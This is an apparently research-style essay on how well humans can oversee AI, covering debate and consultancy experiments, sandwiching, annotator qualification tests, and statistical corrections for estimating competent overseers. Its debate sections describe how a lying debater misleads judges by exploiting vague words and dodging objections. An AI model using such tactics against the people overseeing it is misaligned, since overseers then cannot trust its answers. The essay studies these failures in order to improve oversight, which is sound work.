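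The 19 forecasters did far better than the crowdworkers. Their average prediction scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70 per cent chance to something that then happens. The crowdworkers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5 per cent chance.

But Van Nostrand, the expert whose judgment everyone else was trying to predict, also scored about −4 on her own three-minute estimates. A score that low therefore does not show that a person is incompetent, since they may only have answered quickly.

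The comparison also favoured the 19 in other ways. They put in more effort, and the organisers acknowledge that the crowdworkers had several disadvantages. Van Nostrand read the evidence the 19 had posted, with their opinions removed, before reaching her conclusions, so they may have influenced the answers they were predicting. The crowdworkers arrived too late to do so. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time, pay and instructions, and use conclusions she reached without reading comments from either.

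Even a fair comparison would barely test splitting, because each forecaster considered whole claims. It would come closer to testing another part of the overseer's job, working out what someone else would think after more reflection. The group's score also doesn't show how the 19 forecasters differed. Most of their improvement on Van Nostrand's first estimates came from the first two predictions, so many of the others could have been mediocre without lowering the average much.

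### How much people differ

OpenAI's records of its labellers are the closest these projects come to individual scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that shared many labellers with the book study, reports how often labellers preferred the same summary as the researchers. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. The weakest labellers agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the best about 85 per cent of the time on the easiest.

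Much of that range probably comes from differences in how hard the comparisons were rather than in the labellers' skill. The researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent on the easiest, a range nearly as wide. Isolating skill would require testing labellers on the same comparisons.

The project fired its lowest performers during the work, which would have narrowed the differences among those who stayed. Excluding labels from workers who agreed with the researchers less often did not improve the model trained on the remaining labels. Perhaps the remaining workers were similar in ability, or the extra labels helped the model more than their mistakes hurt it.

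All this concerns how well people judge finished text. Only the relay asked participants to decide how to divide a problem, and it produced no individual scores. A few employees did the splitting in Ought's experiment, and a program did it in the book study. People probably differ in how well they handle small pieces of work, but these studies barely show how much they differ in splitting, the skill amplification depends on most.

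We also can't infer what share of the population could do the job from small, self-selected groups like these. The relay players were programmers who volunteered to solve maths puzzles in their own time. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 18 had a university degree. For *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, so an average over all the work would mostly describe a handful of people.

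Correcting for who took part requires knowing how the participants differ from other adults. If the skill is rare, even that correction would not help much, because groups this small could easily include nobody who has it.

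## Testing people as judges of arguments

Judges are easier to test than people who split questions, because the investigator can usually mark a verdict right or wrong. Researchers have tested human judges since at least 2019, and the larger studies since 2022 have included more than 800 of them. Most of them judged only a few questions each, so the results describe groups much better than individuals.

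### What a fair test needs

An overseer's job is to judge questions whose answers nobody knows, but an investigator can only score her on questions with known answers. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to study that job despite this limit. The investigator picks a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then supervise the AI without help from the experts and decide when its answers are good enough. The experts check the results only at the end.

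*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an example test in which people with no medical training would try to get an AI to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. Everyone may be in that position once AI systems know more than the best experts, but in this test doctors could still find the mistakes afterwards.

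A test of debate has to meet some further conditions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell list several:

- The investigator knows the true answer.
- The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the truth beforehand. Otherwise the honest debater wins however poor the judge is.
- The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, she might as well answer the question herself.
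- The judge can check some facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and she hasn't, nothing they say will help her.
- The liar has no "tells", such as a change in tone of voice or a pause to invent something, which an AI would not have.
- The full case for the true answer is too long to fit into the debate, so the debaters have to find the points that matter.

An experiment can easily include tells, or signs that someone is lying, by accident. In the game where people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, the judge could ask each side to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player describes the picture, while a human liar struggles to invent details that fast, so the judge would score well without evaluating any arguments.

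Irving and Askell also want the debaters to be good at winning. If they are beginners, honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well yet. Letting debaters practise against one another and keeping the winners would help, although they might still miss a better way of lying.

Their own informal trial shows how hard it can be to tell who is at fault for a wrong verdict. Two debaters argued about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. The question is roughly whether algorithms that toss coins can quickly solve any problems that other algorithms can't. The debaters could quote snippets of definitions from Wikipedia. To avoid tells, they wrote the debate with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed the transcript to several other laypeople. Even the layperson in the room sided with the liar.

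In the first debate, the judge misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected this simple mistake because they couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. The first judge, a layperson, might have done well under those rules, so any estimate of the share of people who can judge competently applies only to the rules used to test them.

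### Physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for better debate rules. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they first planned to show debates to many Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with and without the debate. They worried that the workers would rush, even if they screened for smart ones. They then switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them.

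The team wanted questions that smart, attentive people often get wrong, so the high failure rate doesn't show how often the same judges would fail on ordinary questions. Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts.

Barnes and colleagues mostly blamed the free-form format, which let the liar dodge questions. For example, when the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density, the liar asked what that meant and then asked a question of his own. The judge lost track of which objections the liar had answered.

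The liar could also exploit vague words. Suppose he claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each statement is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice. If the honest debater attacks one statement, the liar can choose whichever meaning makes that statement true.

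Under the team's later rules, each debater backs a claim with two to four subclaims, in at most 250 characters, and the other raises objections. The debate then moves to one disputed objection, and the process repeats until the judge has only a narrow claim to decide. A debater can also cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent, which human players have to approximate. This forces a dishonest debater to say, for example, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 before knowing which statement the honest debater will attack. The judge is told to assume that exactly one debater is honest, so one clear lie can decide the debate.

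Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but still worried about long arguments whose flaw neither debater could find. They gave up large statistical comparisons to improve the rules faster, so their work offers a possible standard for judges but no estimate of how many people would meet it.

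### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Reading comprehension is a convenient subject for debate tests because the text determines the answer and the debaters can quote from it. Several studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in which neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard questions of this kind.

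Later studies had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired debaters from a university debate team and let them read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Using experienced debaters partly meets the need for skilled liars. The researchers also asked participants whether they could guess who else was in a debate, which was a useful check because a judge who recognises someone's style may also recognise how that person lies.

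Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate in front of human judges, again with the text hidden from the judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that these non-expert judges were up to 88 per cent accurate. That is close to the OpenAI team's target, but it is a result for the judges as a group, on questions that a passage in the story can often settle. A judge who does well on these might do much worse when the debaters disagree about physics and have no text to quote.

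### Overseeing an assistant that is usually right

People may often have to check a single AI that is right most of the time, with no opponent to point out its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues tested this with a chat assistant. Their participants, who were not domain experts, answered four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or questions about QuALITY stories that they had only five minutes to look at. They saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked.

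People working with the assistant did better than either did alone. People answered 57 per cent of the exam questions correctly on their own and 75 per cent with the assistant. Their accuracy on the stories rose from 49 to 77 per cent with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 57 per cent on the exam questions and 59 per cent on the stories, or about 66 and 67 per cent with more elaborate prompting.

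Recchia and colleagues doubt that this shows much skill at oversight. They reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. People may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. But longer conversations probably happened on harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless.

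Some rough arithmetic supports their suspicion, though. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores about 57 per cent, as these participants did alone. If she instead accepts the answers of an assistant that is right 57 per cent of the time whenever she doesn't know, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75 per cent. That would account for the whole improvement even if she caught none of the assistant's mistakes. The same calculation for the stories gives 72 per cent, below the actual 77, so people may have added more there by checking the text. The calculation assumes that the assistant does equally well on questions she can and can't answer, which is probably a little generous.

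This strategy stops helping once the AI has all the overseer's knowledge. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and gave them a tutorial that took about 18 minutes and included questioning strategies from the earlier experiment. Each person then answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to an AI. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly.

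Participants on their own were right 55 per cent of the time, which rose to 71 per cent after the conversation. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the AI's direct answer every time.

The cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong are more informative. Each of the 192 participants had one such case, and 72 of them, or about 38 per cent, ended up with the right answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew contradictions out of the AI, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. So participants showed clear signs of good questioning in roughly a fifth of the 192 cases.

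Half of the participants also read short arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did no better overall, but they were right more often when the AI was wrong. This exploratory result needs to be replicated, but it fits the idea that an opponent is most useful when the AI makes a mistake.

More time might help people judge arguments better. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers could research each question online for about 20 minutes, but could not use other AI systems. For every question, an AI gave an answer and an argument for it, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the freelancers, it also suggested what to look up to check its answer.

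The freelancers with these suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without them 74 per cent. Neither group did better than they would have by copying the AI's answers. Doing research also made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than the short study that oversight isn't easy, because the freelancers had time, pay and outside sources. But nobody argued the other side, so the result doesn't show how well the freelancers would have judged debates.

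### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with firm views. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

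Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0. The paper highlights debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics. Compared with the judges' own first answers, however, debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4 to about 56 per cent.

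Judges were especially vulnerable to a lone adviser arguing for a false answer. In the 140 consultancy sessions where the judge was right at first and the consultant argued against her, she stayed right only 49 per cent of the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of all debate sessions and 22.9 per cent of all consultancy sessions. For sceptics, this rate did not differ clearly between the two methods.

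In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on less familiar topics. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Participants either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant. Roughly half of the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic.

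People who judged alone went from 41.3 per cent correct before a debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. These percentages imply a group of about 92, with 38 and then 53 correct. The improvement was statistically significant, but 92 coin tosses could easily produce either score. A separate group, who later discussed their verdicts, went from 52 to 63 per cent after reading a debate, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Consultancy again produced no improvement. The debates probably helped, but the judges remained far below the 90 per cent that the OpenAI team wanted.

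The judges' confidence was somewhat informative about whether they were right. Among people who had read debates on the question they were judging, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer who kept only these confident verdicts would discard more than 70 per cent of the total, and a quarter of those left would still be wrong.

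### Who took the tests

None of these groups was a random sample of adults. The table shows how researchers chose their judges in the studies of general reasoning and factual questions. Where it gives two accuracies, the first is for people working alone or before any help.

| Study | People recruited | People excluded, and how | Questions per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers, then more able and motivated judges | Less able workers, by screening | Varied | Target above 90% |
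| Bowman and colleagues | 10 people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company | The best unaided scorer on each of the two tasks | 100 alone, 100 with the assistant | 57% to 75% (exams), 49% to 77% (stories) |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversations | 192 people on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 97% | Those who averaged under two minutes a question or failed more than three comprehension questions | 4 | 55% to 71% |
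| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 106 UK freelancers on the website Upwork | Those who had been late, uncommitted or uncooperative in a short trial task | 48 | 73% and 74% at the end |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people on Prolific, from a pool of 650 | Most of the pool, by a multi-stage screening that included surveys of beliefs; later, some low-quality sessions | About 9 debates and 7 consultancies | 63% to 70% with debate |
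| Carro and colleagues | 507 people on Prolific | Those whose first language was not English or whose approval rate was too low | 1 | 41% to 58% with debate |

Most of these filters removed careless people, so the results probably overstate how well a random adult would do with the same questions and time. An approval rate, for example, measures how often researchers accepted a person's earlier work. The online research study also allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer passed the task to someone else, so a score may not belong to the person who did the trial task.

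Bowman and colleagues excluded people for the opposite reason. One person in each group of five did far better than the others without the assistant, scoring 84 per cent against an average of 57 for the rest on the exam questions, and 89 against 49 on the stories. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Leaving them out made sense for sandwiching, which needs people who know less than the AI, but it means that an estimate of how many people could oversee an AI would miss people who might qualify.

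Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from a pool of 650, looking for equal numbers of people with opposing beliefs. Many of those they turned away might have judged just as well, so the selection rate of about 10 per cent is not a pass rate.

### How much judges differ

A group's average accuracy isn't enough to work out what share of its members are competent judges. Suppose a group is right 70 per cent of the time on average, and competence requires 90 per cent. Everyone might score about 70 per cent, so that nobody qualifies. But the average would be the same if a fifth of the group scored 95 per cent, and so qualified, while the rest scored about 64.

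To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs many verdicts from each judge. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one question, which kept one debate from influencing the next but made it impossible to separate good judges from lucky ones. Nine debates each is not much better, because a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run will often judge anywhere from five to eight of them correctly.

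The 106 freelancers provide the best evidence because each answered 48 questions. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in the group without research suggestions and 6 points in the group with them. If every freelancer had the same 74 per cent chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. If their true abilities had also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, that figure would have been almost 12. Large differences between people therefore seem unlikely on this task.

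One of the statistical models that Recchia and colleagues fitted supports the same conclusion. It estimates how much probability people put on the right answer, which depended much more on the question than on the person. In a typical case, someone gives the right answer a probability of 75 per cent. A person one standard deviation better or worse would give it about 80 or 69 per cent. If the question were one standard deviation easier or harder, the original person would give the right answer about 88 or 56 per cent.

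But people can get similar scores because they all trust the AI. If all 106 freelancers had copied its answers, each would have scored exactly 75 per cent, and the scores would not have shown who was a skilled judge. Each freelancer saw 12 wrong answers from the AI. Counting how many of those each person caught would measure skill better than the total score does, though 12 questions is still a short test.

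Other measures of ability were only weakly related to judging accuracy. In the study with 192 people, accuracy correlated at 0.25 with a numeracy test and 0.15 with a formal logic test, and it had no significant relationship with two other reasoning tests. Scores based on four questions are so noisy that the true correlations could be considerably higher. For now, though, developers have little reason to think they could find good judges with an ordinary reasoning test.

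Recchia and colleagues also tested something closer to the overseer's role in amplification, where a model learns from the overseer's example. They showed the AI one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and had it answer 72 new questions. Participants would earn a bonus if this raised the AI's accuracy from 75 to at least 85 per cent. None of the 192 participants earned the bonus, and the highest accuracy was 84.9 per cent.

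That person had written unusually long conversations, and the researchers suspect that the AI benefited mostly from having more room to think. The best of 192 results will also be partly luck. A result of zero out of 192 is therefore weak evidence of how many people could oversee an AI, especially since the AI learned from a single conversation each time. The method is still promising because it scores people by what an AI learns from them, which the other studies don't attempt.

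The two people whom Bowman and colleagues left out are the clearest sign of large differences between people. They answered 100 questions each, so luck can't plausibly explain a lead of 27 or 40 points. But they answered without the assistant, so their lead may reflect what they knew or how fast they read. It is unknown how often they would have caught the assistant's mistakes. Testing the same people on two separate sets of debates, to see whether the same ones do well on both, would be more useful than measuring another average.

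### Why the results differ

Some studies found that help from an AI made people much more accurate, while others found no benefit. Much of the difference probably comes from what the judges could check. When debaters argue about a story the judge can't see, a quotation can supply the missing fact. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most in this situation, and less when judges have to give up a belief they already hold. They offered this explanation for AI judges, who gained little in their experiment, but it also fits the human results, where accuracy was highest in debates about a hidden text and lowest among judges who often started with a false belief. It would also predict failure in the physics debates, where judges heard true facts arranged in a misleading way.

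It doesn't explain the failure in 2022, when the debates were also about stories. Carro and colleagues describe those debates as short and conducted without full access to the information. An honest debater with only one or two turns may not have time to expose a misleading quotation.

How effective debate appears also depends on what it is compared with. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser, so debate can do much better than consultancy while raising judges' initial accuracy by only a few points. An AI that is right 75 per cent of the time is much harder to beat, because anyone who trusts it completely gets 75 per cent and a sceptical judge loses points whenever she rejects a correct answer. Debate could also be compared with people working without an AI. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people for the freelancers' task, but treated their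 results as exploratory because the group was small.

The same percentage can mean different things, because guessing gives 25 per cent on the four-option exam questions and 50 per cent on the two-option questions. A score of 75 per cent is therefore more impressive on the exam. Researchers also chose questions for different purposes. The OpenAI team looked for problems that defeat clever people, while Rahman and colleagues used an AI and then their own judgment to find claims that were hard but checkable. Anyone estimating what share of the population could oversee AI would first have to decide which of these resembles the questions overseers will face.

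## Turning test scores into a share of the population

Even when test questions closely resemble the job, the fraction of people who pass can be several times larger or smaller than the fraction who are competent. Luck causes some competent people to fail and some mediocre people to pass. If competence is rare, there are so many mediocre people that the lucky ones can make up most of those who pass.

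### Why a pass rate is not a share

Suppose 2 per cent of adults judge debates correctly 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else manages 70 per cent. These figures are illustrative, though several groups of judges in the experiments above scored close to 70 per cent. An investigator gives 10,000 adults a test of 20 questions and passes anyone who gets at least 17 right. If each question is an independent trial, someone with accuracy a passes with probability

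Σ C(20, k) aᵏ (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 17, 18, 19 and 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the person gets right.

About 173 of the 200 competent judges (86.7 per cent) pass. The other 9,800 people get 14 questions right on average, but about 1,050 of them (10.7 per cent) reach the pass mark of 17 by luck. In total, 12.2 per cent of people pass, which is six times the true share of competent judges, and only about one in seven of those who pass is competent.

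The pass rate also depends heavily on the pass mark, even though the people stay the same:

| Pass mark | Competent judges who pass | Others who pass | Overall pass rate | Passers who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 98.9% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 5% |
| 17 of 20 | 86.7% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 14% |
| 19 of 20 | 39.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 51% |

With a pass mark of 19, the pass rate looks close to the true 2 per cent, but this is a coincidence. Most of the competent judges failed, and about half of those who passed are not competent.

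*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports pass rates for three versions of an entry test for people who would label the emotions in recorded speech. In the first version, 40 per cent passed. The second used recordings with more obvious emotions but added questions that compared recordings, and the pass rate fell to 23.5 per cent. The third dropped the added questions, and the rate rose to 55.9 per cent. The job was the same each time, so none of these figures is the share of people who can do it.

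### Correcting for lucky passes

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. Let p be the true share of competent people, r the pass rate, t the true-pass rate (the fraction of competent people who pass) and f the false-pass rate (the fraction of everyone else who passes). Everyone who passes belongs to one of these two groups, so

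r = tp + f(1 − p).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* rearranges this to get the share:

p = (r − f) / (t − f).

In the example, that is (0.1223 − 0.1071) / (0.8670 − 0.1071), or 0.0152 / 0.7599, which gives back the 2 per cent.

The correction matters most when the raw rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to adjust for the mistakes of an AI model that classified whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The model correctly matched 87.1 per cent of similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2 per cent of the others. With those error rates, the correction leaves a raw figure of 20 per cent at 20 but lowers one of 5 per cent to about 2.

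The formula is exact if the investigator knows all three rates, but r comes from a sample. If the investigator in the example had tested 1,000 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share would run from about −0.7 to 4.7 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a share of 2 per cent from zero. With 10,000 people, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.8 per cent.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat t and f as known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that most of the standard methods it compares make this assumption. A small error in f can matter more than sample size. If nobody were competent and everyone judged at 71 per cent accuracy instead of 70 per cent, 12.6 per cent would pass, more than in the original example. An investigator who assumed 70 per cent accuracy would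 conclude that about 2.4 per cent of people were competent.

To measure t and f, the investigator needs some people whose competence is already known. The investigator could give a few hundred people several hundred questions each, group them by their long-run accuracy, and see how each group does on the short test. If competence is rare, few of these people may be competent, so the investigator might have to recruit some competent people deliberately.

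The test must also separate the two groups well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small. For example, if 30 per cent of competent people and 20 per cent of the others pass, any error in the pass rate becomes ten times as large in the estimated share. If the two groups pass equally often, the formula divides by zero.

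A test that nobody passes is no more useful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or less, because the correction works by reweighting positive results and there were none. The same problem affects the experiment by Recchia and colleagues in which none of the 192 participants earned the bonus for teaching an AI to question better. Nobody can turn that zero into a share of the population without knowing how often a competent overseer would have earned the bonus.

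### Testing the same people again

A developer who wants to hire judges cares more about what fraction of the people who passed are competent than about the competent share of the population. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this fraction as tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), which is 14 per cent in the example. If the people who passed took a second test with 20 new questions, about 150 competent people and 112 others would pass again, so 57 per cent of the remaining group would be competent. A third test would raise this to about 92 per cent, but one in three of the competent people would have failed at least one test.

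Companies use tests in series. Annotators for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) language models had to pass four, covering reading and writing, sensitive topics, judging the quality of answers, and writing answers.

The improvement to 57 per cent assumes that ordinary judges pass only by luck, so that their first result doesn't predict their second. But suppose half of them judge at 60 per cent accuracy and half at 80. Their average is still 70 per cent, but the false-pass rate doubles to 21 per cent, because the better half pass 41 per cent of the time. The better half are also more likely to pass the second test. Only 15 per cent of the people who passed both tests would reach the 90 per cent bar, so the developer would need longer tests to identify those who do.

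### How the share depends on the bar

People probably don't fall into two or three groups with identical skill. If skill varies smoothly, the share who qualify depends on where the bar is set. If it also follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), 2.3 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations above the average, 0.13 per cent are more than three above it, and about one in 30,000 are more than four above it. Two researchers who agree about how skill varies could therefore give shares that differ by a factor of 17 if one sets the bar at two standard deviations and the other at three.

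The assumption that scores are normally distributed is weakest in the upper tail, which is the part that matters here. Many small, independent influences tend to add up to a bell curve, but the approximation is usually better near the middle than at the extremes. There is also little data to check the tail against, because a random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about 23 who score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and perhaps one who scores more than three above.

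A small group of unusual people could greatly increase the share above a high bar while barely changing the population's average. Suppose 1 per cent of adults have relevant experience, such as years of editing legal arguments, and score, on average, three standard deviations above everyone else. Half of them would clear a bar at three standard deviations. That would raise the share of the population above the bar to about 0.63 per cent, nearly five times the estimate from a normal distribution, but the population's average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. The tail could also be thinner than a normal distribution predicts, for instance if nobody can follow more than a certain number of steps in an argument at once.

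### The adult skills survey

Large surveys of other skills can show how well the normal assumption holds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveys the skills of adults aged 16 to 65. The 2023 round, the most recent, scored literacy and numeracy from 0 to 500. Level 4 starts at 326 points and Level 5, the highest, at 376. The table compares the actual shares of adults reported in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* with the shares expected from a bell curve with the same average and spread.

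| Skill | Average (standard deviation) | Level 4 or 5: predicted | Level 4 or 5: actual | Level 5: predicted | Level 5: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 260 (55) | 11.5% | 11.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Numeracy | 263 (58) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 2.6% | 1.7% |

The bell curve is almost exactly right for the top eighth or so of adults, but overestimates the share at Level 5 by more than half. Level 5 starts only about two standard deviations above average, so the error could be much larger at higher scores. Some of the difference may come from the test. The OECD left out the hardest kinds of literacy task, partly because they would have taken too long, and says the survey therefore provides no direct information about what adults at Level 5 can do.

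The survey is useful because it was designed to represent all adults, not just volunteers or online workers, and because it tests some of the skills a judge needs. At Level 4 in literacy, people can handle long texts with distracting information and assess subtle relationships between evidence and claims. The OECD thinks people at Level 5 may be able to evaluate arguments and the reliability of unfamiliar sources. Without further training, at most 11.7 per cent of adults could judge debates if doing so required Level 4 literacy, and at most about 1.1 per cent if it required Level 5.

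But nobody has shown that judges need either level. An honest debater might make a dense text simple enough for another 31 per cent of adults, those at Level 3. A high score wouldn't be enough either, because the survey doesn't test whether people can resist a misleading argument or split a question without taking control away from the user. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, numeracy and logic scores were only weakly related to how well people judged an AI's answers.

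The share also varies a lot between countries. In Finland, 35 per cent of adults are at Level 4 or 5 in literacy, compared with 2 per cent in Chile. Anyone estimating the share of competent overseers would therefore have to specify which population they mean.

Multiplying together the shares of people who have each skill an overseer needs could make competent overseers seem far rarer than they are. The calculation is right only if the skills are unrelated. If the job took five skills and a tenth of adults had each, multiplying would give one person in 100,000, but if the same people had all five, the share would be 10 per cent. The OECD finds that literacy and numeracy are correlated, and other reasoning skills may well be too.

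### Qualification tests for annotators

Researchers who pay people to label text usually test them first. These tests resemble an overseer's work more than the adult skills survey does, but the people who take them are much less representative of the population.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could evaluate document summaries. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Of the 200 who took the first test, 62 failed a check for whether they were reading the instructions. Another 112 made more than one mistake in rating three summaries for qualities such as grammar and faithfulness to the original. The remaining 26, or 13 per cent, qualified for a task that took about an hour, and 12 finished it.

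The 12 workers who passed the longer task were 6 per cent of the original 200, but this does not show that 6 per cent of people can evaluate summaries. Workers only had to finish the task to pass it, and seven of the 26 never completed its first part, perhaps because they had other things to do. One of the 12 who finished submitted most of the work in less time than people normally need to read the documents.

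The first test may not have found especially skilled workers either. If it amounted to 18 yes-or-no ratings, and all 138 workers who passed the attention check had the same 84 per cent chance of getting each one right, about 6 would get a perfect score and 21 would make one mistake. In fact, 8 got a perfect score and 18 made one mistake. The workers may still have differed in skill, but the pass rate alone is not evidence that they did.

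Zhang and colleagues mainly looked for workers who agreed with one another, and the final group agreed more closely than three researchers who did the same hour-long task. But workers can agree and still be wrong. On a sample of 50 later ratings, the correlation between the selected workers and experts was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the sample was too small to tell whether the workers were good or bad judges of this task.

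Other qualification tests give very different pass rates. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, recruited online workers with science or engineering degrees to recognise risky tutoring conversations. Of the 33 who took a ten-question qualification test, 24 (73 per cent) passed. Their degrees may have helped, but the different task and pass mark could explain the whole difference.

In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) gave two tasks to workers with different approval records. The harder task was to find every mention of two people or things in a short document. Fewer than a quarter of workers with approval rates below 99 per cent did well on it. In a follow-up with workers who had higher approval rates and at least 1,000 approved tasks, 60 out of 92 did well. Many more people did well on the easier task, rating how positive or negative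 sentences were.

These percentages leave out everyone who gave up. In the main experiment, 216 people completed the harder task, but 657 opened it and returned it unfinished. If people dropped out of the follow-up at the same rate, and none of them could have done the task, its 65 per cent success rate would fall to about 16 per cent. Some people probably returned the task because they disliked the pay or the unusual interface, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. Kummerfeld found more returns in the groups that performed better, which suggests that workers who expected to do badly dropped out.

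Some well-known projects have no published pass rate. OpenAI screened the labellers for its InstructGPT models, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports only that about 40 people were hired, not how many applied. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75 per cent of the time and could respond well to sensitive requests, but treated these cut-offs as flexible. The chosen labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, while a separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77 per cent of the time. The screening may still have worked, since OpenAI was partly looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but the result shows that passing a test for one quality may reveal little about another.

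Researchers sometimes decide in advance how many people to keep. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) trained 30 people as judges and removed the quarter who agreed least with the rest, along with anyone who gave poor explanations. The procedure would have removed at least a quarter of the judges however good they were. The label "superforecaster" also depends on rank, because it goes to the top scorers in forecasting tournaments. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count objects in pictures, set the pass mark at 87.5 per cent rather than 100 to keep enough annotators.

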